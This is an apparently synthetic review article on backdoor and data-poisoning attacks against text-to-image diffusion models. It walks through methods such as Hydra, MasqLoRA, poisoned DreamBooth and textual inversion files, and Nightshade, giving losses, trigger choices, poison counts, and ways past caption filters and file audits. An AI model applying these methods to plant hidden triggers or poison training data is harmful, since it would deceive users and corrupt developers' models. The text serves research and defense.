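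Larger numbers of triggers cause trouble, and the formula suggests why. Each edit shifts every word in proportion to its similarity to that edit's trigger. A word with a similarity of only 0.1 to each of 50 triggers receives 50 shifts, each about a tenth of a full one. If the shifts point in unrelated directions, they add up to 0.1 × √50, or about 0.7 of a full shift. With 500 triggers, the total is about 2.2 full shifts, which is more than enough to turn the word into something else. Earlier triggers also move, so later backdoors weaken those already in the model.

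Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Hydra*, tested this on a larger scale. They imagine a public model that many people in turn download, add backdoors to, and upload again. In their main experiment, eight attackers modified Stable Diffusion 1.5 one after another, using the same method and dividing up to 500 pairs of source and target objects among them. Human judges then checked whether triggered images showed the target and whether ordinary images matched their prompts.

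| Pairs | EvilEdit: triggered / ordinary | Text encoder attack by Struppek and colleagues: triggered / ordinary | Hydra: triggered / ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78% / 60% | 74% / 91% | 99% / 98% |
| 150 | 56% / 41% | 60% / 91% | 98% / 99% |
| 250 | 39% / 45% | 66% / 91% | 99% / 98% |
| 500 | 26% / 22% | 63% / 81% | 98% / 97% |

EvilEdit's decline fits the estimate above. Its FID also rose from 40 with 50 pairs to 81 with 500, compared with 19 for the clean model, so anyone who tried the backdoored model would notice something was wrong. The attack on the text encoder kept ordinary images mostly intact but lost many of its backdoors.

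Wang, Zhang and colleagues' method, Hydra, trains both the text encoder and the denoiser. It first searches a list of rare words for triggers that already push a prompt towards the target without disturbing prompts about other things. Training then teaches the encoder to keep the triggers distinct. It also includes ordinary captions with a trigger added and the picture unchanged, so that a trigger has no effect without its assigned object. The choice of words proved essential, because with random rare words and the same training, 93% of triggered images still showed the target but only 45% of ordinary images matched their prompts.

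These comparisons probably overstate Hydra's advantage. The human judges saw 100 images per model, too few to cover every pair when there were 500, though an automatic check with CLIP gave similar results. The judges gave VillanDiffusion a success rate of 0% at every number of pairs, but Chen and colleagues measured 91% in their own tests of single backdoors, so VillanDiffusion's settings may not have suited the task.

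Later attacks on the same model can also weaken an earlier backdoor. Hydra's success rate fell from 99% to 89% when five other attacks followed it, but was 98% when it came last. Someone who downloads a model after a series of attacks may therefore receive several weakened backdoors, planted by people who didn't know of each other.

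## Personalization files as carriers of backdoors

Many people who run an image generator on their own computers add files that let it depict something new, such as a pet, a celebrity or a drawing style. Most of these files tie a word to a set of pictures, so an attacker can plant a trigger with the same tools by supplying the wrong pictures. The contents of the file determine what the backdoor can do.

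### What the files store

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, introduced textual inversion, which learns one new word. A text encoder begins by looking up each token in a dictionary that gives it a vector. Gal and colleagues add an entry for an invented word, S*, and search for the vector v that best reproduces three to five pictures of the new subject. The search minimises the ordinary training loss,

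L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(v))‖²

where z_t is a noisy latent of one of the pictures and c(v) is the encoder's output for a sentence such as "A photo of S*". Only v changes. Because the encoder and the denoiser stay frozen, the new word can only call up things that the model could already draw.

DreamBooth retrains the model itself. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) captions three to five photos of a dog "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare identifier. Training takes about 1,000 steps, or five minutes on one graphics processor. The identifier is built from rare tokens already in the model's vocabulary, because the model would first have to unlearn the meaning of an ordinary word such as "special", and the tokenizer may split a random string into familiar letters. The earliest version for Stable Diffusion used "sks", according to *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models*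 (2024).

LoRA stores a correction to the weights. As *LoRA* (2021) describes it for language models, training freezes each weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is small. For a 768-by-768 matrix and a rank of 16, B and A together hold 24,576 numbers, compared with 589,824 in W. EvilEdit and TWIST each add the product of two vectors to a matrix, which is a LoRA of rank 1. In principle, an attacker could therefore distribute either backdoor as a LoRA file without losing precision.

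Personalization files differ enormously in size. *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives two figures for a textual inversion file, and *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives one for LoRA.

| Method | What it stores | Size for Stable Diffusion | How people share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | One or a few word vectors | 8 to 30 KB | As a new word for the user's own model |
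| LoRA | B and A for many layers | About 25 MB at rank 32 | As an add-on to a base model |
| DreamBooth | A complete retrained model | More than 5 GB | As a replacement for the base model |

DreamBooth training can also produce a LoRA, as in *Few-shot multi-token DreamBooth with LoRa for style-consistent character generation* (2025), so an identifier can be shared without a 5 GB file.

### Training on the wrong photos

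Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, changed the photos but not the training procedures. For example, they paired the phrase "beautiful car" with photos of one Chow Chow dog. Each attack used four to six photos.

The effect of a backdoor triggered by a phrase such as "beautiful car" depends on whether the phrase gets its own token. With textual inversion, the attacker registers the phrase as a single new token with its own vector. The words "beautiful" and "car" keep their old vectors, so prompts that use them separately work as before. With DreamBooth, the phrase keeps its existing tokens, and the denoiser has to learn to produce a dog for a combination that used to produce a car. Huang and colleagues found that such a model produced the dog only some of the time, and that training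 also changed the effects of "beautiful" and "car" when used separately.

A trigger is easier to notice when it is a new token made of one invented word. Training "[V]" on photos of a drinks can caused the prompt "[V] car" to produce cars with the can's texture. Longer phrases avoided this, and even "small nice cat" worked as a trigger for images of a toy duck.

Huang and colleagues measured success for 15 target objects and two triggers, "[V] car" and "[V] fridge". Textual inversion succeeded 99.3% of the time. The DreamBooth results average 85% for the car trigger and 99% for the fridge. (Lin and colleagues later retested both methods on a different task and got 88.7% and 51.3%.)

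These rates do not test whether the method can target one individual, such as a particular politician, which Huang and colleagues see as its main advantage. CLIP only had to decide whether an image looked more like a dog or a car, so the wrong dog counted as a success. When Ruiz and colleagues asked people which method reproduced a subject more faithfully, 68% of the answers favored DreamBooth and 22% favored textual inversion. An attacker who needs an exact likeness may therefore do worse with textual inversion, which Huang and colleagues recommend, than with DreamBooth.

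Huang and colleagues have a good reason for the recommendation, because their DreamBooth models were badly damaged. When they requested backpacks, cars, fridges and four other objects without the trigger, CLIP recognised the right object in only 6% to 43% of images, depending on the object. The clean model scored at least 94% on all seven, and so did the models with a textual inversion backdoor. A DreamBooth backdoor that does this much damage fails condition (d), since anyone who tried the model would notice. Better training might prevent some of the damage. Ruiz and colleagues add a loss that protects the subject's class, but the settings that Huang and colleagues list do not include it.

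Huang and colleagues also write that a single photo can be enough, but their experiment tests something else. They always trained on six pictures, replaced some of the dog photos with ordinary pictures of the trigger's object, and counted how often the trigger still produced a dog:

| Dog photos out of six | Textual inversion, car / fridge | DreamBooth, car / fridge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% / 2% | 2% / 1% |
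| 3 | 75% / 49% | 0% / 60% |
| 4 | 73% / 77% | 3% / 100% |
| 5 | 98% / 99% | 15% / 100% |
| 6 | 100% / 100% | 77% / 100% |

This shows how much contradictory evidence the backdoor tolerates. A single dog photo might work much better on its own than among five car photos.

The attack assumes that the victim downloads a complete model, including its dictionary. Someone who installs a textual inversion file separately normally knows which word it adds, and would find "beautiful car" suspicious. Huang and colleagues suggest searching the dictionary for new tokens, but consider this difficult because the dictionary has tens of thousands of entries. It seems easy if the model uses a standard encoder, because they say the new token goes at the end of the list, so a comparison with the official dictionary would reveal it.

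### A LoRA that does what it advertises

MasqLoRA, the "cool car" attack by Lyu and colleagues, hides a backdoor in a LoRA that users install for its ordinary function, such as drawing attractive cars. Lyu and colleagues trained three versions. The trigger produces a cat in one, a dog in another and a plane in the third.

Simply mixing cat pictures captioned "cool car" into the training data rarely worked, even when 30% of the data was poisoned. An ordinary LoRA trained this way on Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced the target only 5.4% of the time. Lyu and colleagues blame LoRA's low rank, which they think makes it hard to treat two similar phrases very differently. Rank can't be the whole explanation, and the training objective seems to matter more, because EvilEdit separates "beautiful cat" from "cat" with rank-1 changes.

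MasqLoRA adds a loss that acts on the text encoder's vector for the trigger:

L_con = (1 − s_p)² + (1 + s_n)²

Here s_p is the trigger's cosine similarity to the target, "cat", and s_n is its similarity to the harmless word, "car". The loss pulls the trigger towards "cat" and pushes it away from "car". Lyu and colleagues say that this makes the trigger a precise alias for the target, but minimizing the loss moves the trigger well past "cat", on the side away from "car". If "cat" and "car" have a similarity of 0.6, an exact alias would have s_p = 1 and s_n = 0.6, for a loss of 2.56. The lowest possible loss is about 0.61, at s_p = 0.45 and s_n = −0.45. The attack can still work because the LoRA also trains the denoiser on the cat pictures, so the denoiser can learn to associate the displaced vector with cats.

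The denoiser's loss on poisoned examples has a weight of 1 + 5t/T, so the noisiest step counts six times as much as a nearly clean one. This concentrates training on the steps that determine the picture's content. With both changes, the success rate rose to 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL. The rate was low without L_con, but with too much weight on L_con, plain "car" began to produce cats. All the triggered images came from one prompt, "a photo of a cool car", so the test provides little evidence about longer prompts.

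Lyu and colleagues also put backdoors into LoRA files for six art styles, using "high-quality" before the style's name as the trigger. The attack's success rate ranged from 75% to 88%. People often add words like this to prompts, so many users would activate the backdoor, and complaints would probably soon follow.

Users often load several LoRA files together, and the software adds up their corrections: W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, and so on. Lyu and colleagues tested combinations of up to four MasqLoRA files:

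| Files loaded | Object backdoor: success | Object backdoor: CLIP score on ordinary prompts | Style backdoor: success | Style backdoor: CLIP score on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 31.2 | 81.4% | 30.6 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 31.1 | 77.2% | 27.3 |
| 3 | 94.5% | 30.8 | 68.7% | 25.9 |
| 4 | 91.6% | 27.3 | 65.5% | 23.4 |

A real user is more likely to combine one backdoored file with several clean ones, but this combination was not tested. The closest evidence comes from TWIST, whose text-encoder backdoor kept working with most clean LoRA files from Civitai but failed completely with one.

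### Who checks these files?

By late 2024 Civitai hosted more than 225,000 small add-on models, 97% of them LoRAs, according to *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024). Yuan and colleagues report that the site relies mainly on uploaders' own labels, such as "mature content", which are easy to get around. Lyu and colleagues write that sharing sites generally have no dedicated check for backdoors in LoRA files, but they present no survey of the sites' procedures.

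Yuan and colleagues built an audit that tests whether a file has learned a particular concept, such as a named celebrity or a cartoon character, by comparing how the file and its base model remove noise from pictures of that concept. They tried it on 690 models from Civitai, and it was right more than 90% of the time. It would probably miss a backdoor like MasqLoRA's, because the auditor has to name the concept in advance and the base model can already draw a cat. The audit also uses the late denoising steps, where the prompt matters least, while backdoors depend on the early ones.

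Huang, Lyu, Yuan and their colleagues show that backdoored personalization files are easy to make, but they do not report finding one published to deceive users. Yuan and colleagues were not looking for backdoors, so their audit is not evidence that the 690 files were clean.

These files may also become less important. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes a shift towards systems such as PhotoMaker and InstantID, which work from a reference photo at generation time and need no training for each new subject. There is therefore no file for each subject in which to hide a trigger.

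### Is DreamBooth's identifier a backdoor?

An honest DreamBooth model of someone's dog appears to meet all four conditions. The owner deliberately changed the weights, the identifier activates the behaviour, the output is the dog the owner chose, and other prompts still work normally. The training is nearly the same as well. For a denoiser that predicts noise, the DreamBooth loss is

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c_V)‖² + λ · E ‖ε′ − ε_θ(z′_t, t, c_class)‖²

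The first term of DreamBooth's loss trains on the owner's photos with the caption "a [V] dog". The second trains on pictures that the original model generated for "a dog", which keeps the model from making every dog look like the owner's. The attacks by Struppek and colleagues and by Zhai and colleagues pair two losses in much the same way. An attacker can turn DreamBooth into an attack just by changing the photos in the first term.

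Requiring a backdoor's output to contradict the prompt, as a picture of a dog contradicts "beautiful car", would exclude the honest case. But it would also exclude a file that secretly turned every "beautiful car" into one manufacturer's car, which a definition of backdoors ought to cover.

The cases differ in whether the user knows about the trigger. The dog's owner knows about "sks", but if the owner uploads the model without mentioning it, the next user has a hidden trigger, although the weights are identical. DreamBooth builds a backdoor in the technical sense whether or not the trigger is disclosed, and the same is true of the text encoder that ignores words for nudity. An undisclosed trigger is not strong evidence of an attack. Yuan and colleagues found that uploaders sometimes leave out or disguise their trigger words, and that many of the listed ones are not English words.

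### A publisher who plants the trigger to prevent misuse

Wu and colleagues use a backdoor to restrict what people can do with a textual inversion file. Someone who publishes a new word for the Eiffel Tower may not want others to make fake news pictures of it burning. The publisher therefore trains the word so that adding "on fire" produces a red teapot.

The file contains only a vector, with no explicit rule about fire. During training, half of the examples on average pair ordinary captions with pictures of the tower, and the rest pair captions containing "on fire" with pictures of the teapot. Training searches for a vector that makes the frozen encoder and denoiser produce a tower in most sentences and a teapot when the sentence also contains "on fire". Wu and colleagues used five pictures of the subject and two of the teapot.

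They tested four subjects, each with one forbidden word or phrase, and had people check whether the images showed what the prompt requested. With the backdoor, 99% to 100% of the images failed to show it, compared with 2% to 23% for ordinary textual inversion. This is an easier test than most attacks face, because any harmless picture counts as a success, even one without the teapot. A file with three forbidden terms, "on fire", "burning" and "nazi", still reached 99%. But one vector can store only a limited amount of information, so the targets began to merge, and an alarm clock came out shaped like a teapot.

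The block also extends beyond the chosen phrase. "Fire" alone activated it 99.5% of the time, so it might ruin a harmless picture of the tower behind a campfire. Synonyms can get past the block, so the publisher has to list each one. Adding random noise to the vector did not remove the block, and protection stayed at about 93% or higher.

Wu and colleagues assume that the person misusing the file cannot train a new word. That is hard to defend for a subject like the Eiffel Tower, since textual inversion needs only three to five photos. Even for a private subject, a user could generate a few ordinary pictures with the protected word and train a new word on them. The new word would probably reproduce the subject without the block.

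This case meets the definition as fully as MasqLoRA does, but here the publisher has a protective reason to keep the trigger secret. If the publisher listed the blocked words, honest users would understand why they get teapots, but everyone else would know which synonyms to try.

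## Poisoning the training data without access to training

An attacker who can only post captioned pictures on the web seems to have little chance of poisoning a large generator. Developers train these models on hundreds of millions of pictures or more, so poisoning just 1% of the data would take millions of pictures.

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argue in *Nightshade* that an attacker who wants to change what a generator draws for "dog" only has to outweigh the training images of dogs, not the whole dataset.

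### How rare common words are

Shan and colleagues counted how often each noun appeared in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a public dataset of 600 million captioned pictures. They treated the nouns as concepts and found that more than 92% of them each appeared in less than 0.04% of the captions, a property they call concept sparsity. "Dog" appeared in about 0.1%, "dragon" in 0.049% and "alien" in 0.0087%.

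Pictures of puppies and wolves also teach a model something about dogs, so they also counted related words, using distances between the words' vectors from CLIP's text encoder. More than 92% of concepts were still each linked to less than 0.2% of the pictures. A few broad concepts are much better protected. "Portrait", for example, rises from 0.17% of the pictures to 3.28% when related words are included.

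A small share of a huge dataset can still be a lot of images. In LAION-Aesthetic, 0.04% is 240,000 images, and even the word "alien" appears in about 52,000 captions. Shan and colleagues write that a concept generally has training samples "on the order of thousands". That estimate fits a smaller dataset they used in one experiment, but it is too low for words that people often use in prompts.

### Mislabelled pictures

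The simplest attack needs no image editing. To make a model generate cats when prompted for dogs, the attacker collects captions that mention a dog, pairs them with pictures of cats, and posts the pictures online with the captions as alternative text. Visitors to the web page would probably not notice, because browsers show alternative text only when a picture fails to load.

Shan and colleagues tried this on 121 concepts (91 objects and 30 art styles) and four models. They trained one model from scratch on a million captioned pictures. They took the other three, the public models Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, and trained them further on 100,000 new captioned pictures plus the poison. A CLIP classifier then labelled the generated pictures, and 185 people each rated how well 20 of them fitted the prompt.

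With 500 mislabelled pictures per concept, the model trained from scratch failed to draw the requested concept 77% of the time according to CLIP and 82% according to the human judges. With 1,000, those rates rose to 92% and 98%. It took about 750 mislabelled pictures to make the public models fail 85% of the time. Styles were easier to corrupt than objects, probably because a style affects the whole picture.

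Both measures count a failure to draw the requested concept as a successful attack, even if the attacker wanted cats and the model drew a banana.

### Dogs to people, cats to the model

A filter that compares pictures with their captions can catch mislabelled pairs. Nightshade avoids this with clean-label poisoning, which uses pictures that appear to a person to match their captions.

The attacker first picks captions that focus strongly on dogs, each with its real photograph, and generates a set of typical cats with an open model. The attacker then alters each dog photograph slightly, until the part of the model that extracts features from images gives it nearly the same features as one of the cats. If x is the dog photograph, x_a the generated cat, δ the alteration and F the feature extractor, the attacker minimises

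‖F(x + δ) − F(x_a)‖² + α · max(d(δ) − p, 0)

Here d is LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look to people, and p is the largest difference the attacker wants to allow, which Shan and colleagues set to 0.07. The second term penalizes the alteration only when it exceeds that limit, and α sets the size of the penalty. During training, the generator receives a caption about a dog together with features that resemble a cat's, so in effect it still learns from a mislabelled picture.

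Nightshade also needs fewer pictures than plain mislabelling. Ordinary photographs of dogs vary so much that their effects on the model's weights partly cancel out, whereas Nightshade's pictures all push the model towards a typical cat. Fifty of them produced a failure rate of 70% to 80%, and 100 produced 85% on SDXL. Even when a poisoned model drew the right thing, the picture was often malformed. After 50 poisoned pictures, participants considered only 20% of these "correct" images usable.

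The attacker does not need the victim's model. When Shan and colleagues prepared 200 pictures with one model and used them to poison another, the attack succeeded 72% to 90% of the time. It also worked about as well on prompts that put a dog in a rainforest or a Van Gogh painting as on "a photo of a dog".

The damage spreads to related concepts, so replacing "dog" with "puppy" does not avoid it. For SDXL, Shan and colleagues grouped other concepts by how far their text vectors lay from the poisoned one:

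| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts in the group, on average | Failure rate, 100 poisoned pictures | Failure rate, 300 poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

Clean models fail up to 8% of the time by the same measure, so the last group shows no effect. But distance between text vectors does not capture every connection. Poisoning "fantasy art" also affected prompts for paintings by Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist whose name the encoder does not place close to that phrase.

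Later training on clean data weakens the poison's effect only slowly. Stable Diffusion 2, poisoned with 500 pictures, still failed 84% of the time after training on another 200,000 clean pairs.

### How much poison would a real crawl need?

For the model trained from scratch, Shan and colleagues measured how many poisoned pictures it took to reach a 90% success rate as they added more clean pictures related to a concept. The number grew in proportion to the related clean pictures, at about 2% of their total. On average, a concept had 2,260 related pictures in that model's training data, so about 45 poisoned pictures should be enough.

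The public models had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related pictures. If the 2% rule held at that scale, an attacker would have needed about 20,000 poisoned pictures per concept in the original training data. Shan and colleagues did not test this, and the extrapolation may not be safe, because training on a huge crawl may repeat each picture fewer times than training on a million pictures.

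Their tests on public models concern a different situation, because the poison went into the 100,000 new pairs. One hundred poisoned pictures are 0.1% of those pairs, but only about 0.00002% of a 600-million-picture crawl. (An appendix to the paper gives 50,000 new pairs, which would make the share 0.2%.) If the new pairs resembled LAION-Aesthetic, about 100 of their captions would mention a dog, so the model's most recent training data would contain about as many poisoned dog pictures as clean ones. The result is good evidence that a small amount of later training can override what a model learned from a large dataset, but not that 100 pictures can poison the large dataset itself.

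Getting 100 pictures into the new data could also be difficult. If a developer picks 100,000 pairs at random from a crawl of five billion, the crawl would have to contain about five million poisoned pictures for the sample to include 100. Nightshade takes 94 seconds per picture on the graphics card that Shan and colleagues used, so one card would need about 15 years to make them. A small, specialised dataset, such as fantasy art from a few websites, is much easier to poison.

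### Is "dog" a trigger?

Shan and colleagues distinguish Nightshade from backdoors because everyday prompts activate it, with "no triggers necessary", but this is not the most important difference under the four-part definition. The attacker deliberately changes the training data, which satisfies condition (a). The word "dog" can satisfy condition (b), as it did when TWIST used it as a trigger. The attacker also chooses what the model generates instead, a cat, as condition (c) requires, although the reported success rates do not measure whether the images show cats.

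Nightshade fits condition (d) least well, as does TWIST with the same trigger, and the damage is even easier to notice because it spreads to puppies and huskies. Nightshade therefore seems better described as an attack on a concept than as a backdoor. The same method could produce a real backdoor if the attacker chose a phrase that few people type, such as an obscure artist's name, and the damage to neighbouring concepts stayed small.

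Nightshade can degrade a model's output in general if it targets enough concepts. When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts in SDXL, FID rose from 15.0 to 39.6, and even prompts for "a person" gave visibly worse pictures. With 500 concepts, FID was 47.4, close to the 49.4 for random noise. But these attacks used 100 poisoned pictures per concept, so the 250-concept attack mixed 25,000 poisoned pictures with 100,000 clean ones, a substantial poison rate of 20%.

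### Patches and wrong captions

In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested whether the oldest backdoor attack on image classifiers also works on diffusion models if the attacker changes only the data. They stamped a small black and white square on pictures of churches, golf balls and other things, and captioned them all "A photo of a garbage truck". They left the real pictures of garbage trucks unchanged, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the ordinary way.

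With 10% of the data poisoned, 54% of the pictures generated from the garbage truck prompt showed something else with the square on it, 19.4% showed a garbage truck with the square on it, and 26.1% were normal. On other prompts, the model's FID was 22.88, compared with 22.91 for a model trained on clean data.

The 10% figure makes the attack look more efficient than it is. The main dataset had ten classes, and all the poisoned pictures received the same caption. If the classes are about equal in size, there are 90 poisoned pictures for every 100 real garbage trucks, so 47% of the pictures with that caption are poisoned. The same calculation works for a second dataset, which had 15 classes and used binoculars as the target:

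| Dataset and poison rate | Poisoned share of pictures with the target caption | Output: wrong object, with square | Output: right object, with square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes, 5% | 31% | 33.8% | 16.4% |
| Ten classes, 10% | 47% | 54.0% | 19.4% |
| Fifteen classes, 5% | 41% | 52.8% | 37.6% |
| Fifteen classes, 10% | 58% | 69.6% | 24.4% |

The share of generated pictures that show the wrong object is only a little higher than the share of wrong pictures in the training data, so the model mostly reproduces the training mixture. The share with the square increases more, because the square also appears on correctly drawn garbage trucks, although no real garbage truck in the training data had one. Pan and colleagues call this trigger amplification. At a poison rate of 1%, most of the affected pictures show the right object with the square added. At about 5%, most show the wrong object.

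Pan and colleagues call the square a trigger because it serves as one in attacks on classifiers. Here it appears in the training pictures and the output, but the user never supplies it. The prompt "A photo of a garbage truck" activates the behaviour, so this attack has the same problem as Nightshade under condition (d). Condition (c) also holds only in part, since the attacker chooses the square but not which wrong object appears.

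Control over the training loss might not add much to such an attack. Using 500 pictures of cats and dogs, Pan and colleagues compared their method, which changes only the data, with BadT2I, which trains the denoiser against a frozen copy. With half of the data poisoned, BadT2I produced the wrong animal with a patch 58.4% of the time, and the data-only method did so 53.2% of the time. However, BadT2I had the advantage of a separate text trigger, so it could behave normally on ordinary prompts.

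They also tried a clean-label version, in which the captions stayed correct and the images contained the square and noise designed to confuse an image classifier. The model learned to draw the square but never drew the wrong object. Noise aimed at a classifier had little effect on the diffusion model. Nightshade probably succeeds where this failed because it targets features that a generator uses.

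### Data-only attacks with a separate trigger

Lapid and Dubin's attack on ControlNet is a clearer example of a data-only backdoor, because the logo that activates it has to be in the user's guide image. There is less evidence for data-only backdoors activated by prompts.

*Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates above 90% with only ten poisoned samples. The trigger is an ordinary word that fits the sentence, such as "hand" in "an image of a banana and a hand". The target can be any picture, including one unrelated to the prompt.

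Such a picture matches the caption poorly, which makes the association hard to learn. Dai and colleagues therefore add faint noise to the target picture to raise its CLIP similarity to the caption. Similarity rose from about 0.2 to between 0.67 and 0.83, while genuine pictures of these scenes scored 0.31 to 0.34. A filter using the same CLIP model would presumably rate the poisoned pairs as excellent matches.

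They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL and FLUX.1 with a standard LoRA script. The noise made a large difference, especially for simple targets:

| Target picture | Success with the added noise | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed picture of fruit, vehicles or mammals | 100% | 30% to 100% |
| Chessboard | 70% to 100% | 0% to 80% |
| Plain yellow | 40% to 70% | 0% |

Each rate in these ranges comes from only ten images. An image counted as a success if it resembled the target more than it resembled a clean model's picture. The claim of more than 90% holds for the detailed pictures but not for the plain one.

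The ten poisoned pairs made up 77% of the fine-tuning set, which had only three clean pairs, and the attacker trained the model on this set for hundreds of passes. Dai and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for needing to poison 5% of the data, which they consider impractical for models trained on millions of pictures, but their own experiment does not test whether ten pictures would matter in a dataset of that size. Their attack is closer to those that use a personalization file.

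The trigger is also less specific than it first appears. With a detailed target, the word "hand" alone usually activated the backdoor, so people who asked for pictures of hands would find it.

*Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (CVPR 2026) combines a separate trigger with clean-label poisoning. The attacker adds nearly invisible noise to the pictures and rewrites their captions, replacing a word with a synonym and rearranging the sentence. The captions still match the pictures. The combination of wording and sentence structure becomes the trigger. The paper presents this as the first clean-label backdoor for text-to-image models, which is consistent with not counting Nightshade as a backdoor. This attack comes closest to what an attacker with no access to training would want, since neither the poisoned data nor the triggered prompt looks odd.

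Some attackers may not want a trigger. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, 2025) describes training images with hidden logos that lead a model to add those logos to the images it generates, without any trigger words in the prompt.

### Filters and new captions

Developers already filter their data, mainly by removing pairs in which the caption does not fit the picture. Shan and colleagues tested such a filter with a threshold that also rejected 10% of clean pairs. It caught 89% of the mislabelled pictures but only 47% of Nightshade's, and removing those lowered Nightshade's success rate by less than four percentage points. Rejecting pictures with an unusually high training loss also caught 47%. That left 159 of 300 poisoned pictures, more than the attack needs. On a crawl of 600 million pictures, either filter would discard about 60 million clean ones.

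It is hard to check whether a caption matches its image because the filter and the generator use different feature extractors. Nightshade's alterations change the features that the generator's extractor computes but have little effect on those the filter's extractor computes. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that a filter might work better if a developer built it with features closer to the generator's.

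A developer can also replace all the captions with ones written by a captioning model. This should defeat plain mislabelling, because a picture of a cat gets a caption about a cat. But it lowered Nightshade's success rate by only less than six percentage points, because the model still described the altered pictures of dogs as dogs, as the attack requires.

Recaptioning is probably a bigger problem for attacks whose trigger is in the caption. The CVPR attack depends on a particular synonym and sentence structure, which a captioning model would be unlikely to reproduce. However, the developer would have to replace every caption, because the poisoned ones look normal.

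Because of trigger amplification, developers can also look for poison in the images a model generates. Pan and colleagues ran existing detectors on the poisoned training data and on the same number of generated images. For a faint Hello Kitty pattern at a 5% poison rate, one detector's AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.873 on the training data to 0.990 on the generated images. However, the developer has to train a poisoned model first.

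### Nightshade in artists' hands

Shan and colleagues built Nightshade for artists and companies whose work developers use without permission. A website can ask crawlers to stay away, but developers are free to ignore the request. The risk that some pictures might damage their models gives them a reason to respect the request or pay for a licence. Nightshade was downloaded 250,000 times in its first five days. According to the project page for LightShed, a system that removes such protections, Nightshade and the related tool Glaze together have more than 8.8 million downloads. Glaze is meant to stop people from fine-tuning a model to copy one artist's style, and it does little against a large base model. When Shan and colleagues adapted Glaze to poison a base model, they needed about 800 pictures, roughly as many as for plain mislabelling.

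LightShed weakens the case for relying on either tool. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, took advantage of the fact that anyone can download the protection tools and use them to produce as many altered pictures as they like. They trained a network on such examples. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains the steps. The network takes a picture x and reconstructs only the alteration, δ̂. If the entropy of δ̂, a measure of how much information it contains, exceeds a threshold, LightShed flags the picture and subtracts the alteration:

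x_clean = x − δ̂

LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade's poisoned images and flagged no clean ones. It did far better than the filters Shan and colleagues tested, and it makes screening a large web crawl much more practical.

Shan and colleagues anticipated that someone might learn to detect Nightshade. They argued that it would then work as a "do-not-train" label, because developers would leave the flagged pictures out of their training data, as the artists wanted. But a developer who can remove the alteration has no need to leave the picture out. In an announcement from the University of Cambridge, Foerster warns that artists who use Nightshade still risk having their work used for training without their consent.

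LightShed may be less effective against an attacker who keeps the poisoning method private, because the developer would have no tool for making training examples. However, Foerster and colleagues report that one trained network can recognise several kinds of alteration. Developers may not need a specialised network at all. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-to-image models can defeat protective alterations, and predicts that the problem will get worse as those models improve.

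Download figures are weak evidence that Nightshade has affected a commercial generator, because they do not show how many altered pictures people posted, how many ended up in a training set, or whether enough of them targeted the same concept. Shan and colleagues suggest that owners coordinate their choice of concepts, but artists who each choose their own would produce few poisoned images per concept. Shan and colleagues measured damage only in models they had poisoned themselves. They told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about the attack before publishing it.

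## What triggered images are made to do

The argument that backdoors in image generators are dangerous needs three premises:

1. someone other than the attacker uses the altered model;
2. the trigger gets into that person's prompt without their intending it;
3. the resulting image harms that person or somebody else.

The harm depends on the payload, the purpose that the target serves, rather than on the type of target. For example, a swapped object could be a prank, an advertisement or an insult.

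A backdoor in an image model can do new harm if the picture reaches someone who asked for something else, if the clean model could not have made the picture, or if the damage comes from many pictures that each look harmless. The main objection to these attacks is that a backdoor adds nothing when the same person types the trigger and wants the picture, except perhaps on a hosted service that blocks such prompts. For example, anyone can run Stable Diffusion at home without a safety checker, so a secret word that makes it produce nudity gives the person who types it nothing new.

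A backdoor can make a hateful picture or an advertisement seem to come from a trusted service, in response to the victim's own request. An attacker who doesn't need that effect can post the picture online or buy advertising instead.

### Unsafe images for people who asked for a cat

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, made Stable Diffusion 2 respond to "a photo of a cat" with a hateful meme. In their scenario, a company builds its service on a model it downloaded or paid an outside firm to train, and its customers see the meme. An attacker would probably choose a prompt that members of the targeted group often use. Wu and colleagues did not test such prompts, to avoid giving anyone a working attack.

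Researchers used four memes, including Pepe the Frog and an antisemitic caricature called the Happy Merchant. They collected variants of each from the online forum 4chan, captioned them "a photo of a cat", and fine-tuned a text-to-image model on 5, 10, 20 or 50 of them. They then generated 100 images from that caption and used BLIP, a vision-language model, to measure how similar these were to the meme. With five poisoned images, the average similarity was 0.77 for the Merchant and 0.53 for Pepe. With 20, the generated images closely resembled the meme for all four memes.

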